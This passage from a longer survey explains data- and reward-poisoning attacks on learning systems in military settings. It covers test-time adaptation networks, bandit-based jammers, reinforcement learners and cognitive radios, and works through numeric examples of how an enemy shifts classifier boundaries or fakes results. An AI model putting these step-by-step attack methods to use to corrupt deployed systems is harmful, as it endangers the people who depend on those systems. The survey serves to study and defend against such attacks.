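Zhang and colleagues also ran streams of 300 items from ten real datasets. The planner matched the all-knowing attacker on the seven where it could plan 80 steps ahead. On the other three, limits on computing time meant it could plan only 20 steps ahead, and it did worse than that attacker.

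They also proved a limit on what ignorance of the data can cost. Let ε measure the gap between the attacker's estimate of the data distribution and the true one, and let C be the highest possible cost of a single step. The attacker's extra cost is then at most

γ C ε / (1 − γ)²

If there are finitely many possible observations, the guaranteed limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations the attacker has watched. Watching four times as many halves the limit.

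The limit is very loose. At the discount used in the experiments, γ = 0.99, it comes to 9,900 Cε. No attack can have a total cost above 100 C, so the limit is informative only when ε is below about 0.01. With 100 possible kinds of observation, the formula would require over 1.4 million observations to reach that point at 95% confidence. The limit does show that foresight matters less the longer the attacker watches. The evidence that a few hundred steps can be enough comes from the experiments.

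The proof also assumes that genuine data keep coming from the same distribution. When battlefield conditions change, the enemy's estimate goes out of date along with the system's model. In most of these tests, the attacker still knows the learner's starting model and update rule, and can alter every incoming item. An enemy with decoys can add observations but has little power to alter genuine ones.

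### When the system supplies its own labels

The classifiers that Wang and Chaudhuri attacked received a label with every example. A self-labelling classifier has only its current boundary to go by.

Suppose a sensor measures a single quantity, such as the strength of an echo. In this invented example, clutter averages 0 and vehicles average 10. The boundary is the midpoint between the two averages, which starts at 5. Whenever the system labels an object as clutter, it moves its clutter average a tenth of the way towards that object's reading. The vehicle average stays at 10.

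The enemy sets out an object that measures just under 5. The system labels it clutter, the clutter average rises from 0 to 0.5, and the boundary rises to 5.25. The next object measures just under 5.25. The boundary is always halfway between the clutter average and 10, so a move of one tenth towards the boundary closes a twentieth of the gap to 10. After k objects the gap has shrunk from 10 to 10 × 0.95ᵏ, and the boundary stands at

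10 − 5 × 0.95ᵏ

| Objects shown | Clutter average | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 18 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 6.4 | 8.2 |

A vehicle measuring 8 was well clear of the boundary at the start. After 20 objects the system takes it for clutter.

Every label in this attack was correct because the objects weren't vehicles. Human analysts checking the labels would have agreed with the system, so they would not have stopped the boundary from moving. They would have helped afterwards, when real vehicles started to fall on the wrong side. Without their corrections, the system labels a missed vehicle as clutter and learns from it, which moves the boundary from 8.2 to 8.3, so each missed vehicle makes the next one slightly easier to miss.

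If the system also updated its vehicle average, the problem would get worse. Suppose vehicles are spread evenly between 6 and 14. With the boundary at 8.2, the system recognises only the vehicles above it, which average 11.1. The vehicle average would rise towards 11.1, and the boundary would rise with it.

The enemy needs only a rough idea of where the boundary is. If it keeps every object a full unit below the boundary, it needs 28 objects instead of 18 to push the boundary past 8. Placing an object above the boundary is a worse mistake than placing it too far below, because the system reports a vehicle and someone may go and look.

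So far the enemy's objects have been the only clutter the sensor sees, and genuine clutter changes the result a great deal. After the 20th object, a single ordinary return measuring 0 pulls the clutter average down to 5.8 and the boundary to 7.9, and the system recognises the vehicle measuring 8 again. If the enemy supplies a share v of everything the system labels as clutter and the rest averages 0, the boundary settles on average at

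5 + 5v/(2 − v)

An enemy that supplies half of the observations can hold the boundary at about 6.7, but it needs to supply three quarters to hold it at 8. There is no runaway like the height sensor's, because genuine clutter near 0 is always on the clutter side of the boundary and the system never stops learning from it.

Most ground sensors pick up clutter all the time, which makes this a serious obstacle for the attacker. The obstacle is weaker in quiet places and at quiet hours, as it was for the height sensor. Designers can also remove it by accident if, to save computing power, they have the system skip returns that are easy to classify because these seem to add little to its training. The system would then discard the genuine clutter at 0 and keep the enemy's objects at the boundary.

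The opposite rule, learning only from objects at least 2 units from the boundary, protects the system. Under this rule, twenty enemy objects move the boundary to 6.9, and no number of them can move it past 8. But the system also ignores genuine objects near the boundary, which are the ones it most needs to learn from if a new type of vehicle gives a weaker echo.

### Neural networks that adapt while in use

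Neural networks can also learn without labels. In test-time adaptation, a trained network keeps adjusting some of its parameters on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, to cope with conditions missing from its training. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) trained a network on small photographs in ten categories. With its parameters frozen, it classified 93% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 19% after the researchers drastically reduced the contrast. After adapting to 40 batches of 200 low-contrast photographs, it classified 84% of such photographs correctly.

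The network adapts in two main ways. The first uses layers, found in many image networks, that rescale each internal signal by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. Adaptation recalculates both from recent inputs. The second adjusts parameters to make the network's predictions more confident, by reducing the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the probability it assigns to each category. This is a softer form of self-labelling. If the network gives a 60% chance that an image shows a truck, the update raises that figure, whether or not there is a truck.

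Rescaling makes how the classifier treats one image depend on the others in its batch. Suppose one internal signal averages 4 across a batch of 200 images, and an image of a vehicle stands out at 8. If an attacker replaces ten of the other images with ones that produce a signal of 84, the average rises to 8 and the vehicle no longer stands out.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, exploited this dependence. In each batch of 200 images, they tried to make the network assign a particular wrong category to one randomly chosen image, without changing that image, by optimising a few of the others. On ImageNet-C, a large collection of photographs degraded with noise, blur and simulated weather, ten malicious images (5%) succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against all six adaptation methods tested. On CIFAR-10-C, the degraded version of a ten-category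 photograph collection, ten images succeeded only about a quarter of the time, but forty (20%) succeeded between 83% and 93% of the time. Malicious images can also reduce accuracy across the rest of the batch. On ImageNet-C, twenty per batch raised the error rate on the remaining images from under 50% to at least 70%.

This attack worked mainly through the averages, which these methods recalculate for every batch. It did not need to change the network permanently, but the malicious images had to arrive in the same batch as the target. An enemy would therefore have to drive the decoys alongside the vehicle, because showing them the day before would not work.

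Cong and colleagues studied lasting damage. One of the methods they attacked, DUA, updates its stored averages after each image, as the height sensor does. The weight given to each new image starts near one tenth and gradually falls to about one two-hundredth, so ten images are enough to replace more than half of the stored averages. After Cong and colleagues fed DUA ten poisoned images, the accuracy of a network trained on 100 categories fell from 76.2% to 41.8% on ordinary photographs. They didn't need to optimise the images against DUA, because adding random noise was enough.

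The ten images had such a large effect partly because they came first, when the weight was highest. Cong and colleagues tested the effect of order with a smaller network and blurred photographs. When 500 clean images followed 500 poisoned ones, the network got 66% right, almost the same as after only 50 poisoned ones. When the clean images came first, it got 44%. The clean images repaired the damage, as genuine clutter does in the vehicle example, and Cong and colleagues describe recovery as inevitable for their attacks. But recovery took a lot of clean data. With another method, TTT, 5,000 clean images raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and then 100 poisoned ones lowered it by 22.6.

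### How much the attack loses under realistic limits

Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the network's current parameters and can see everyone else's images in the batch, for instance through an insider. Cong and colleagues assumed much less knowledge, but in their main tests they fed in the poisoned images without any genuine ones in between. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that such assumptions may have exaggerated the danger. Its attacker knows only the network's initial parameters and can't see other people's images. The attack takes place while the network is adapting and genuine images are also arriving, and every input the attacker sends counts towards the number allowed.

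Under these rules the earlier attacks did little. On CIFAR-10-C the average error across seven adaptation methods was 18.3% with no attack, 20.1% under an adapted version of Wu and colleagues' attack and 21.7% under one of Cong and colleagues'. Su and colleagues then designed two stronger attacks within the same rules, which raised the average to about 36%. The averages conceal large differences between methods, as these error rates on genuine images show:

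| Images | Adaptation method | Frozen network | Adapting, no attack | Adapting, strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | TENT | 44% | 20% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10-C | CoTTA | 44% | 16% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10-C | ROID | 44% | 16% | 19% |
| ImageNet-C | TENT | 82% | 63% | 78% |
| ImageNet-C | CoTTA | 82% | 63% | 69% |
| ImageNet-C | ROID | 82% | 53% | 60% |

TENT updates a classifier to reduce the entropy of its predictions on whatever data arrives, and poisoning made it far worse than the frozen network on CIFAR-10-C. CoTTA and ROID average their parameters over many updates, so a single batch changes them less. Even under the strongest attack, both made fewer errors than the frozen network.

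These comparisons favour adaptation because the test images are so badly degraded that a frozen network performs poorly. When conditions haven't changed, adapting brings little benefit and still exposes the network to attack. The network that fell from 76.2% to 41.8% would have stayed at 76.2% without adapting.

Su and colleagues' attacker sends in an image, receives the network's predicted probabilities, and uses them to keep its own copy of the network up to date. An enemy would struggle to do this, because a radar doesn't report its probabilities to the aircraft it is tracking. In a separate test on three of the adaptation methods, one of the new attacks produced an average error of 45% when the attacker had the live parameters, 42% when it had the updated copy, and 28% when it had only the initial network. With no attack, the error was 19%. The other attack depended less on the updated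 copy and reached 35% with only the initial network. So an enemy that captured a system before its mission and received none of its outputs afterwards could still do damage, but noticeably less.

Research since then has mostly tried to make the attacks harder to notice. If an attack pushes many inputs into one category, the system suddenly reports that category much more often, and an operator can see this without knowing any true labels. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, designed inputs that make a network misclassify only images carrying a trigger, while its other predictions keep their usual proportions. They report a success rate of around 90% for an attacker who knows the initial network but not the adaptation method. In 99.9% of the optimisation steps, the change that would have strengthened the attack conflicted with the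 change that would have hidden it, and they prioritised success. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends poisoning during use to federated systems.

Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, like Wu and colleagues', requires the attacker's inputs to share a batch with the target. This may be easier on a battlefield than on a cloud service with thousands of users. A camera filming at 25 frames a second fills a batch of 200 in eight seconds, and ten frames last less than half a second. Producing the right image is harder. In all four studies, the researchers edited photographs digitally, often pixel by pixel. An enemy would have to get the same effect with paint, smoke or decoys, seen from an angle the enemy doesn't choose. When Wu and colleagues required the malicious images to look like ordinary snow or fog, 20 of them in a batch still succeeded between 64% and 84% of the time, but even the snow was computed to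 suit the particular network.

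## Faking results so that bad tactics look successful

Some systems learn which of their own actions work, and an enemy can mislead them by faking the results. British intelligence deceived people this way in the summer of 1944, when Germany was launching V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless jet aircraft, at London from northern France. The launch crews set each bomb's range in advance and couldn't see where it landed, so they needed reports from England to correct their aim. The German spies who sent those reports were secretly working for the British.

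### The V-1 reports

The bombs came from the south-east, so those that flew too far landed north-west of the centre. If the Germans thought they were overshooting, they would reduce the range, and more bombs would fall short of the crowded centre.

Accounts differ on how the agents created this impression. According to *The Double-Cross*, a popular retelling, they reported hits on central London as overshoots, and bombs that had fallen short as direct hits. According to telescoper.blog's *Doodlebug Summer* (2014), the agent code-named Garbo reported accurately, but only on bombs that fell to the north-west, because some bombs hit such well-known places that a lie about them would have exposed him.

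True reports, like false ones, can mislead a crew if the enemy chooses which ones get through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bombs scatter along the line of flight in a bell curve centred on the target, with a standard deviation of 5 miles. Half of them overshoot, by 4 miles on average, and a crew that hears only about those will shorten the range by 4 miles. About a fifth of the next bombs still overshoot, by an average of 2.8 miles, so the crew shortens the range again. The only clue is that the reports now cover about a fifth of the bombs launched, down from half.

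The Germans also had a source of information that the British didn't control. *The Double-Cross* says they relied entirely on spies, but *Doodlebug Summer* and the aviation site Plane Historia mention that some V-1s carried radio transmitters, which signalled where the bombs came down. In the usual account, Max Wachtel, who commanded the launch regiment, saw that the transmitter data didn't match the agents' reports, and trusted the agents.

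Historians generally credit the deception with some effect, and a common estimate is that it kept about a quarter of the bombs from hitting the London Civil Defence Region. That estimate depends on a guess about where the crews would have aimed without the false reports. It is also hard to work out the crews' actual aim from the craters, because the bombs' guidance was crude and guns and fighters brought many of them down.

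### Choosing between options with unknown payoffs

A crew that picks a range setting, waits for a report and picks again faces what mathematicians call a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The learner chooses among K options, or arms, without knowing their average payoffs. Each trial returns the chosen arm's average payoff plus some noise, and the learner sees only that result. Its regret is the total payoff it loses by not always choosing the best arm.

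To keep regret low, a learner has to try every option often enough to find the best, and then mostly stop trying the others. One simple method, ε-greedy, chooses the option with the best average so far, except in a small and usually shrinking share of rounds, when it picks at random. Another, UCB1, gives each option an index and always chooses the highest:

index = average result so far + √(2 ln t / N)

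Here t is the number of trials so far and N is the number that used this option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the learner tries the option and grows slowly while the learner tries others, so the learner occasionally retries every option.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved in 2002 that if results lie between 0 and 1, and an option's average is lower than the best by a gap Δ, UCB1 will on average try that option at most

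8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

times in T rounds. The guarantee is good for the learner, but it also limits how often an enemy has to interfere.

### Why faking results is cheap

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees which option a learner chooses and the true result, and can lower the result before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to choose a particular option in nearly every round, even though it isn't the best one. Jun and colleagues proved that the attacker can succeed against both ε-greedy and a version of UCB with total changes that grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which doubles between a thousand rounds and a million.

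The attacker leaves the target's results alone. Whenever the learner tries another option, the attacker lowers the result just enough to keep that option's average below the target's. It doesn't know the true averages, so it adds a safety margin. Against ε-greedy the margin is 2β(N), where N is how often the learner has tried the target and

β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) ln(π²KN²/3δ) )

with σ the size of the noise and δ a small probability of failure that the attacker accepts. With the settings Jun and colleagues used in their simulation, the margin is 0.67 after one trial of the target and 0.04 after a thousand.

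The attacker has to fake few results, because a good learner rarely tries an option once it looks bad, and there is nothing to fake until it does. Making the target look better would take far more faking, because the learner chooses the target in almost every round and the attacker would have to improve the result each time.

In one simulation, an ε-greedy learner with two options chose the worse one 6 times in 10,000 rounds without interference and 9,994 times under attack. Over ten million rounds, a UCB learner chose the worse option 156 times without interference and all but two times under attack.

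### A jammer with two techniques

Suppose a jammer has two techniques: A, which disrupts the enemy's radio link in 80% of attempts, and B, which does so in 60%. The jammer chooses between them using UCB1 and counts an attempt as a success if the enemy's transmitter falls silent. The enemy is saving a countermeasure to B for an assault, so it wants the jammer to settle on B. All the numbers in this example are invented.

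Whenever the jammer uses B, the enemy reacts normally. When the jammer uses A, the enemy usually keeps transmitting meaningless traffic as though its link still worked, so A appears to succeed only 10% of the time. B's apparent success rate is 50 percentage points higher. The guarantee then limits A to an average of about 300 trials in 10,000. A really disrupts the link in about 240 of those 300 trials, and the enemy has to hide 210 of these successes.

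| Trials in total | Most trials of A, on average | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 225 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 299 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 373 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 446 | 0.04% |

UCB1 typically stops trying A much earlier than the guarantee requires, once A's bonus has shrunk to about the size of the gap. For a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 trials, setting √(2 ln T / N) equal to 0.5 gives N ≈ 74.

The logarithm helps the enemy only if there are many trials. In a campaign of 100 trials, the bound is 152, which guarantees nothing. A jammer that chooses a technique several times a second completes 10,000 trials within an hour or so, but an artillery battery that learns from strike reports might not reach that number in an entire war.

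The enemy also gains from the deception before the assault, because B disrupts its link less often than A would. On the day of the assault, the enemy switches on its countermeasure and B stops working. By then the jammer has recorded about 6,000 successes for B in 10,000 trials, so B's average would fall to 50% only after 2,000 failures in a row. If the enemy keeps disguising A's successes meanwhile, the jammer will go back to A only a few dozen times.

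A jammer that learned from only its last 1,000 trials would abandon B much sooner. But it would also keep discarding the results that made A look bad, so by the same reasoning as before, it would test A about 55 times in every 1,000 trials. The enemy would have to feign for as long as the jammer operated, and the number of feints would grow in proportion to time. Discarding old data works against the attacker here, although it helped Kloft and Laskov's attacker.

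The example works because B is a fairly good technique. By faking failures for A, the enemy can promote B with little effort even if B is mediocre, but not if B is useless. If B succeeded only 20% of the time, the apparent gap between them could be at most 0.2, because A's apparent success rate can't fall below zero. The bound on trials of A would then rise to about 1,850 in 10,000, with the enemy hiding every success. If B never worked, no gap would be possible, and the enemy would also have to fake successes for B for as long as it wanted B used.

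Jun and colleagues' attacker faced no such limit, because it could lower a result by any amount. In their UCB simulations, it made a large change early on, which lowered the rival option's average so much that the learner rarely chose it again. An enemy can't do this to a jammer that records only success or failure, because every failure counts the same. Jun and colleagues noted that bounded or discrete results would need a new analysis.

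In other respects, the mathematical attacker resembles the real one. It has to see both the learner's choice and the true result. The enemy's radio operators are well placed to do this because they are the ones being jammed. They can usually tell which technique is in use, and they know better than the jammer whether their link has failed. A hacker tampering with a news website, one of the settings Jun and colleagues had in mind, would probably find this harder.

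### Attacks on learners of unknown design

Jun and colleagues designed a separate attack for each type of learner. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes an attack that works even when the attacker doesn't know the type. The attacker estimates each option's average from the true results it observes. When the learner tries anything but the target, the attacker lowers the result by the estimated gap between that option and the target, plus a margin for error in both estimates. This succeeds against any learner whose regret grows only logarithmically, and the total change to the results again grows only logarithmically.

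The proof uses the fact that a learner can keep its regret low only by rarely choosing what looks worse, so once the attacker has made the target look best, the learner rarely chooses anything else. In simulations, the general attack had to alter the results slightly more than Jun and colleagues' attack tailored to ε-greedy, and much more than their attack tailored to UCB.

Liu and Shroff also studied learners that store their results and update in one batch, which resembles retraining between missions. Their attacker alters the stored results before the update. In 1,000 simulated trials with five options and 1,000 stored results, the attacker always targeted the worst option and succeeded every time. The changes amounted to less than 10% of the size of the original results for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling, which chooses options at random according to how likely each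 is to be best.

The batch attacker sees all the stored records before it changes any. A battlefield enemy would have to break into a database to do that. Otherwise, it can only fake results one at a time, before it knows which will matter.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* and in Liu and Shroff's work, each option's average payoff stays fixed. A designer who expects an active opponent might choose an algorithm from the adversarial family, which assumes that payoffs can change arbitrarily. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023), an attacker can still make any such algorithm with low regret choose a target option in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while altering payoffs by a total amount that becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds. These algorithms are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single option only as judged by the results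 they receive, which the attacker has falsified. Other researchers have built bandit algorithms that tolerate a limited amount of corruption.

The attacker may also change the action and leave the reported result accurate. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020), whenever the learner chooses anything but the attacker's target option, the attacker replaces that choice with the worst option, and the learner attributes the poor result to its own choice. If the attacker knows each option's true average result, the number of rounds in which it must intervene grows only with ln T, where T is the total number of rounds. A military version might be an enemy that interferes with the navigation of guided weapons only when they approach from one direction. The system would learn from these real misses that this approach doesn't work.

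### When actions change the situation

A bandit's choice has no effect on the options it faces next. A robot vehicle's choice of road does, because it determines which junction comes next. Reinforcement learning covers such cases. The learner is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. What it learns is a policy, a rule for which action to take in each state. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a score Q(s, a) for each action in each state and updates it after every step:

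Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on later rewards. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the best score available in the new state. This term can spread the effect of a false result to decisions far from where the enemy faked it. If the enemy makes a river crossing look dangerous, the score for taking the road to the crossing also falls, and then the score for turning onto that road.

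*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attack's success depends on how much the attacker can change a single reward. Below one threshold the learner is provably safe, and above a second, higher threshold the attack can succeed. An enemy that can only change the results slightly, for instance by switching off its transmitter a moment later than it otherwise would, may therefore be unable to teach the system a policy.

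They also compared attackers that follow a fixed rule with attackers that adapt to what the learner has learned so far. Under mild conditions, an adaptive attacker can teach the policy it wants in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the number of states, while fixed-rule attackers need exponentially many. An invented example may help explain why. An attacker wants to teach a vehicle something at the end of a row of ten junctions, each with two exits, and any wrong turn sends the vehicle back to the start. A vehicle that turns at random reaches the end about once in 1,024 attempts. An attacker who watches the vehicle can reward the correct turn at the first junction, then at the second, and so on, leading it to the end in a few dozen attempts. An enemy that can observe how the system reacts therefore has a large advantage over one that stages the same scene every day.

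An attacker can also change the consequences of an action. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze (2020) study an attacker that alters either the rewards or the probabilities of moving from one state to another while trying not to be noticed. They proved upper and lower bounds on how much tampering the attack requires, both when the learner plans in an already altered environment and when it learns step by step from altered feedback. Under mild conditions, the attacker could teach any policy it chose. In an earlier version, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), they describe this as mathematically the same problem as machine teaching, the study of how to choose the best lessons for a learner, but with a hostile teacher.

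An enemy could change transitions in the field by felling trees across a road or jamming a data link in one valley. These changes are real, so a second sensor would confirm them. They also take labour and equipment, whereas feigning results mostly takes restraint.

The later paper *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents an attack on a series of learners by an attacker who at first knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm. The attack is provably close to the best possible for someone who knows both. Attacking a series of learners closely resembles an enemy's situation when it faces one unit after another, all with the same equipment.

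Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked algorithms that use a neural network instead of a table of scores. The attacker did not know which algorithm was in use or how the environment worked. By falsifying the rewards in a small fraction of training steps, the attacker made several widely used algorithms learn poor policies in simulated control tasks, including tasks in a physics simulator. The attacks aimed only to make the algorithms perform badly, which is easier than teaching them a particular policy.

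Theorists are still working out when reward poisoning is possible. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies this question for linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and the chances of moving between states are linear functions of known features.

These results apply to systems that keep learning from rewards an attacker can alter, not to a system that learned its tactics in a simulator and then stopped learning. In the field, the danger depends on where the rewards come from. A vehicle rewarded for reaching its destination can check its own position, but a jammer rewarded for silencing a transmitter has to judge its success by what the enemy's transmitter does.

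### Teaching a radio to avoid its best settings

Researchers worried about attacks on radios before they had these theorems. A cognitive radio senses which frequencies are in use and adjusts its channel, power, data rate and other settings in response. In *Security in Cognitive Radio Networks*, Clancy and Goergen (2008) pointed out that an attacker can teach a learning radio the wrong things by manipulating its environment. Clancy was partly based at a US Department of Defense laboratory. They called evasion attacks on radios "sensory manipulation" and poisoning attacks "belief manipulation".

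Their main example is a radio that scores each combination of settings by

f = w₁P + w₂R + w₃S

where P stands for low power use, R for data rate and S for security, and the weights w reflect what the user needs. An attacker can't change P or S, which follow directly from the settings. It can change R by jamming. To keep the radio off its stronger security setting s₂ and on a weaker one s₁, it jams whenever the radio tries s₂, and reduces the data rate from r₂ to some r₁ below

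r₂ − (w₃/w₂)(s₂ − s₁)

In an invented example, the weights are 0.5 for data rate and 0.3 for security, the strong and weak settings score 1.0 and 0.4 for security, and the normal data rate is 1. The attacker then has to slow the link by just over a third, to below 0.64, and only during the radio's occasional tests of the strong setting. The radio learns to avoid that setting, which leaves its traffic easier to intercept. As with the bandit, it also stops testing the option that the attacker has made look bad.

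People can make the same mistake. Clancy and Goergen describe an engineer setting up a wireless link that fails every time the encryption is on. If an adversary is jamming the link only at those times, the engineer may eventually blame the encryption and turn it off.

In another of their scenarios, an attacker teaches a radio to interfere with the licensed owner of a channel. The radio is a secondary user, allowed to transmit when the owner is silent, and it scores itself by its throughput minus the interference it causes. The attacker jams the channel whenever the owner is silent, using a signal that the radio's sensors can't detect. The radio then gets through only when the owner is transmitting, so it learns to transmit at those times. They also speculated that this behaviour could spread like a virus if a radio that had learned it disturbed its neighbours in a way that taught them to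 do the same.

Clancy and Goergen based these claims on reasoning and did not test them in an experiment or a simulation. They stressed that the attack on the scoring function works only on radios that learn online. A radio that records its surroundings once and then searches offline for the best settings is immune, because the settings it tries don't affect what it records. A system that is retrained between missions can still be vulnerable if its records include the results of its own trials, because the enemy's faked results then become training data for the next version.

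Bahrak and Park (2013), in *Security of Spectrum Learning in Cognitive Radios*, analysed a simpler case mathematically. Their radio can sense only one channel at a time. It keeps an estimate, called a belief, of the probability that each channel is free, and updates it from what it observes. The attacker has the same kind of equipment and can jam one channel per time slot, in a fraction α of the slots.

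When nobody attacks and the channels are alike, the radio's best policy is always to pick the channel with the highest estimated chance of being free. Bahrak and Park proved that under a sufficiently heavy attack, a policy that chooses partly at random does better. The random choices return the radio to channels that the attacker has made to look busy, much as the forgetful jammer goes back to technique A.

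Bahrak and Park also calculated how quickly a monitor would notice the attack. Suppose a free channel stays free for the next slot with probability 0.9, so 10% of transmissions fail without an attack. If the attacker makes a fraction α of the otherwise successful transmissions fail, the failure rate rises to 1 − 0.9(1 − α). Their formula implies that raising α from 10% to 30% does more harm but lets the monitor detect the attack with about one-seventh as many observations. An attacker that interferes only when the radio tries one particular setting can keep α very low, which makes the attack harder to detect.

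### Deceiving jammers

Deception can also protect a radio from a jammer. *Reinforcement Learning for Deceiving Reactive Jammers in Wireless Networks* (Pourranjbar, Kaddoum and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that lures the jammer onto a victim channel while the real users communicate on safe ones. The users learn by reinforcement which channels to use and how to divide their power. In simulation, the method outperformed two other learning-based defences and a random search, and the total power the users received came close to the theoretical optimum.

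The transmitter in *DeepFake* (2020) sends a short fake transmission to provoke an attack that wastes the jammer's energy. If the jammer doesn't respond, the transmitter uses the rest of the time slot for real data. The paper's mathematical analysis shows that this works when the jammer attacks often, but not when it seldom does.

In both designs, the user learns and the target is a reactive jammer, which attacks when it senses a signal. Fooling a jammer that follows a fixed rule is evasion. If the jammer learned which channels were worth attacking, the same bait would poison its learning, because each attack on the victim channel would seem to succeed.

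In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a radio facing a jammer uses Q-learning to choose its power and its modulation, the way it encodes data on the signal. The jammer's sensitivity depends on whether it jammed in the previous time slot, so the radio's choices influence how the jammer behaves next. The radio doesn't know the jammer's rule and learns only from rewards. If a hostile operator replaced that jammer with one that attacked only a single modulation, the radio could learn to avoid that modulation, as in Clancy and Goergen's example.

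In *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026), the jammer is itself a learning system. After each frame, a short block of transmission, its reward is the disruption it caused, minus a penalty if it infers that the receiver detected it. It makes this inference one frame late, using a statistical test. When the receiver does detect jamming, the transmitter moves to a new channel, and the jammer loses time finding it again.

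An opponent can manipulate this feedback because much of it depends on how the opponent behaves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong waveform causes disruption worth 0.8, a weak one causes 0.5, and the penalty for detection is 0.5. If neither is detected, the jammer prefers the strong waveform. Now suppose the transmitter ignores the weak waveform but changes channel whenever it meets the strong one, whether or not the receiver's detector has raised an alarm. If the jammer takes each change of channel as a sign of detection, the strong waveform scores only 0.3 (0.8 minus 0.5), and the jammer settles on the weak one. The drawback for the transmitter is the extra channel changes, which become rarer as the jammer gives up the strong waveform.

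An attacker may also corrupt the signals that a receiver trains on. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024) describes an attack on a neural-network receiver that keeps retraining on pilots, known symbols that the transmitter inserts so that the receiver can learn how the channel distorts them. The attacker disturbs the pilots, and retraining on them makes the receiver misread the data that follow. If pilots made up a twentieth of the transmission, the attacker would need to transmit only a twentieth of the time.

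*SATversary* (2025) describes a poisoning attack on systems that recognise a satellite's transmitter by small quirks in its signal. The attacker gradually shifts the stored example of a genuine transmitter until the system accepts the attacker's transmitter. This resembles the slow drift of the height sensor more than a faked result. The number of steps needed depends on how closely a signal must match the stored example for the system to accept it, and how closely it must match for the system to learn from it.

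## Teaching the system a false picture of the enemy's habits

An enemy has to fake results to mislead a jammer about how well the jammer's techniques work, but it can mislead a system that studies enemy behaviour without faking any. Such a system uses opponent modelling, which means estimating how an adversary behaves from its past actions and choosing the best reply to that estimate. The enemy can behave one way until the estimate settles and then do something else. Every raid in the system's records really happened, so an analyst checking them for errors would find none.

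### Guarding two routes

Suppose a defender has two supply routes and can guard only one at a time. In this invented example, a successful attack is worth 10 points to the enemy on route B and 1 point on route A, and an attack on the guarded route is worth nothing. The defender's system counts past attacks and guards A only when recorded attacks on A exceed ten times those on B. If the enemy picked its targets at random in the recorded proportions, no other rule would lose less.

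The records start with one attack on each of two routes, A and B, and the guard is on B. The enemy attacks A ten times and succeeds each time. The count is now 11 to 1, so the guard moves to A and the enemy attacks B. That raises the count on B to 2, the guard returns to B, and the enemy needs ten more attacks on A to move it again.

| Attacks so far | Recorded on A | Recorded on B | Route guarded next | Enemy's total gain |
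|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | B | 0 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | A | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 2 | B | 20 |
| 21 | 21 | 2 | A | 30 |
| 22 | 21 | 3 | B | 40 |

The enemy gains 20 in every 11 attacks. A defender could halve that by ignoring the records and choosing at random, guarding A with probability 1/11 and B with probability 10/11. An attack on A then gains 1 with probability 10/11, and an attack on B gains 10 with probability 1/11, so either gains 10/11 on average. No sequence of attacks can do better, because nothing the enemy does affects where the guard goes next. Even always guarding B would limit the enemy to 1 per attack.

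The enemy can succeed without knowing the exact count. Suppose it makes five extra attacks on A before its first strike on B and keeps that margin afterward. In each later cycle, five of its ten attacks on A hit the guarded route, so it gains 15 instead of 20. That is still 50 percent more than it could get against the random guard.

A longer record of past attacks delays the enemy but doesn't stop it. If the system started with 100 recorded attacks on each route, the enemy would need to make 901 attacks on route A before its first strike on route B. After that, it would need only ten more attacks on A before each further strike on B, the same as with a shorter record.

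### Get taught and exploited

Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, named this the "get taught and exploited" problem in 2007. Designers of poker programs face it because they want to profit from weak opponents without becoming exploitable themselves. A program can protect itself by playing an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a strategy guarantees at least a fixed average result, called the value of the game. The one-in-11 guard is an equilibrium strategy, and the value of that game is a loss of 10/11 per attack. But an equilibrium strategy gains little extra from an opponent's mistakes.

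Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, described a program that starts from an approximate equilibrium and adjusts as it watches. It estimates how often the opponent takes an action in a given situation as

(pN + c) / (N + n)

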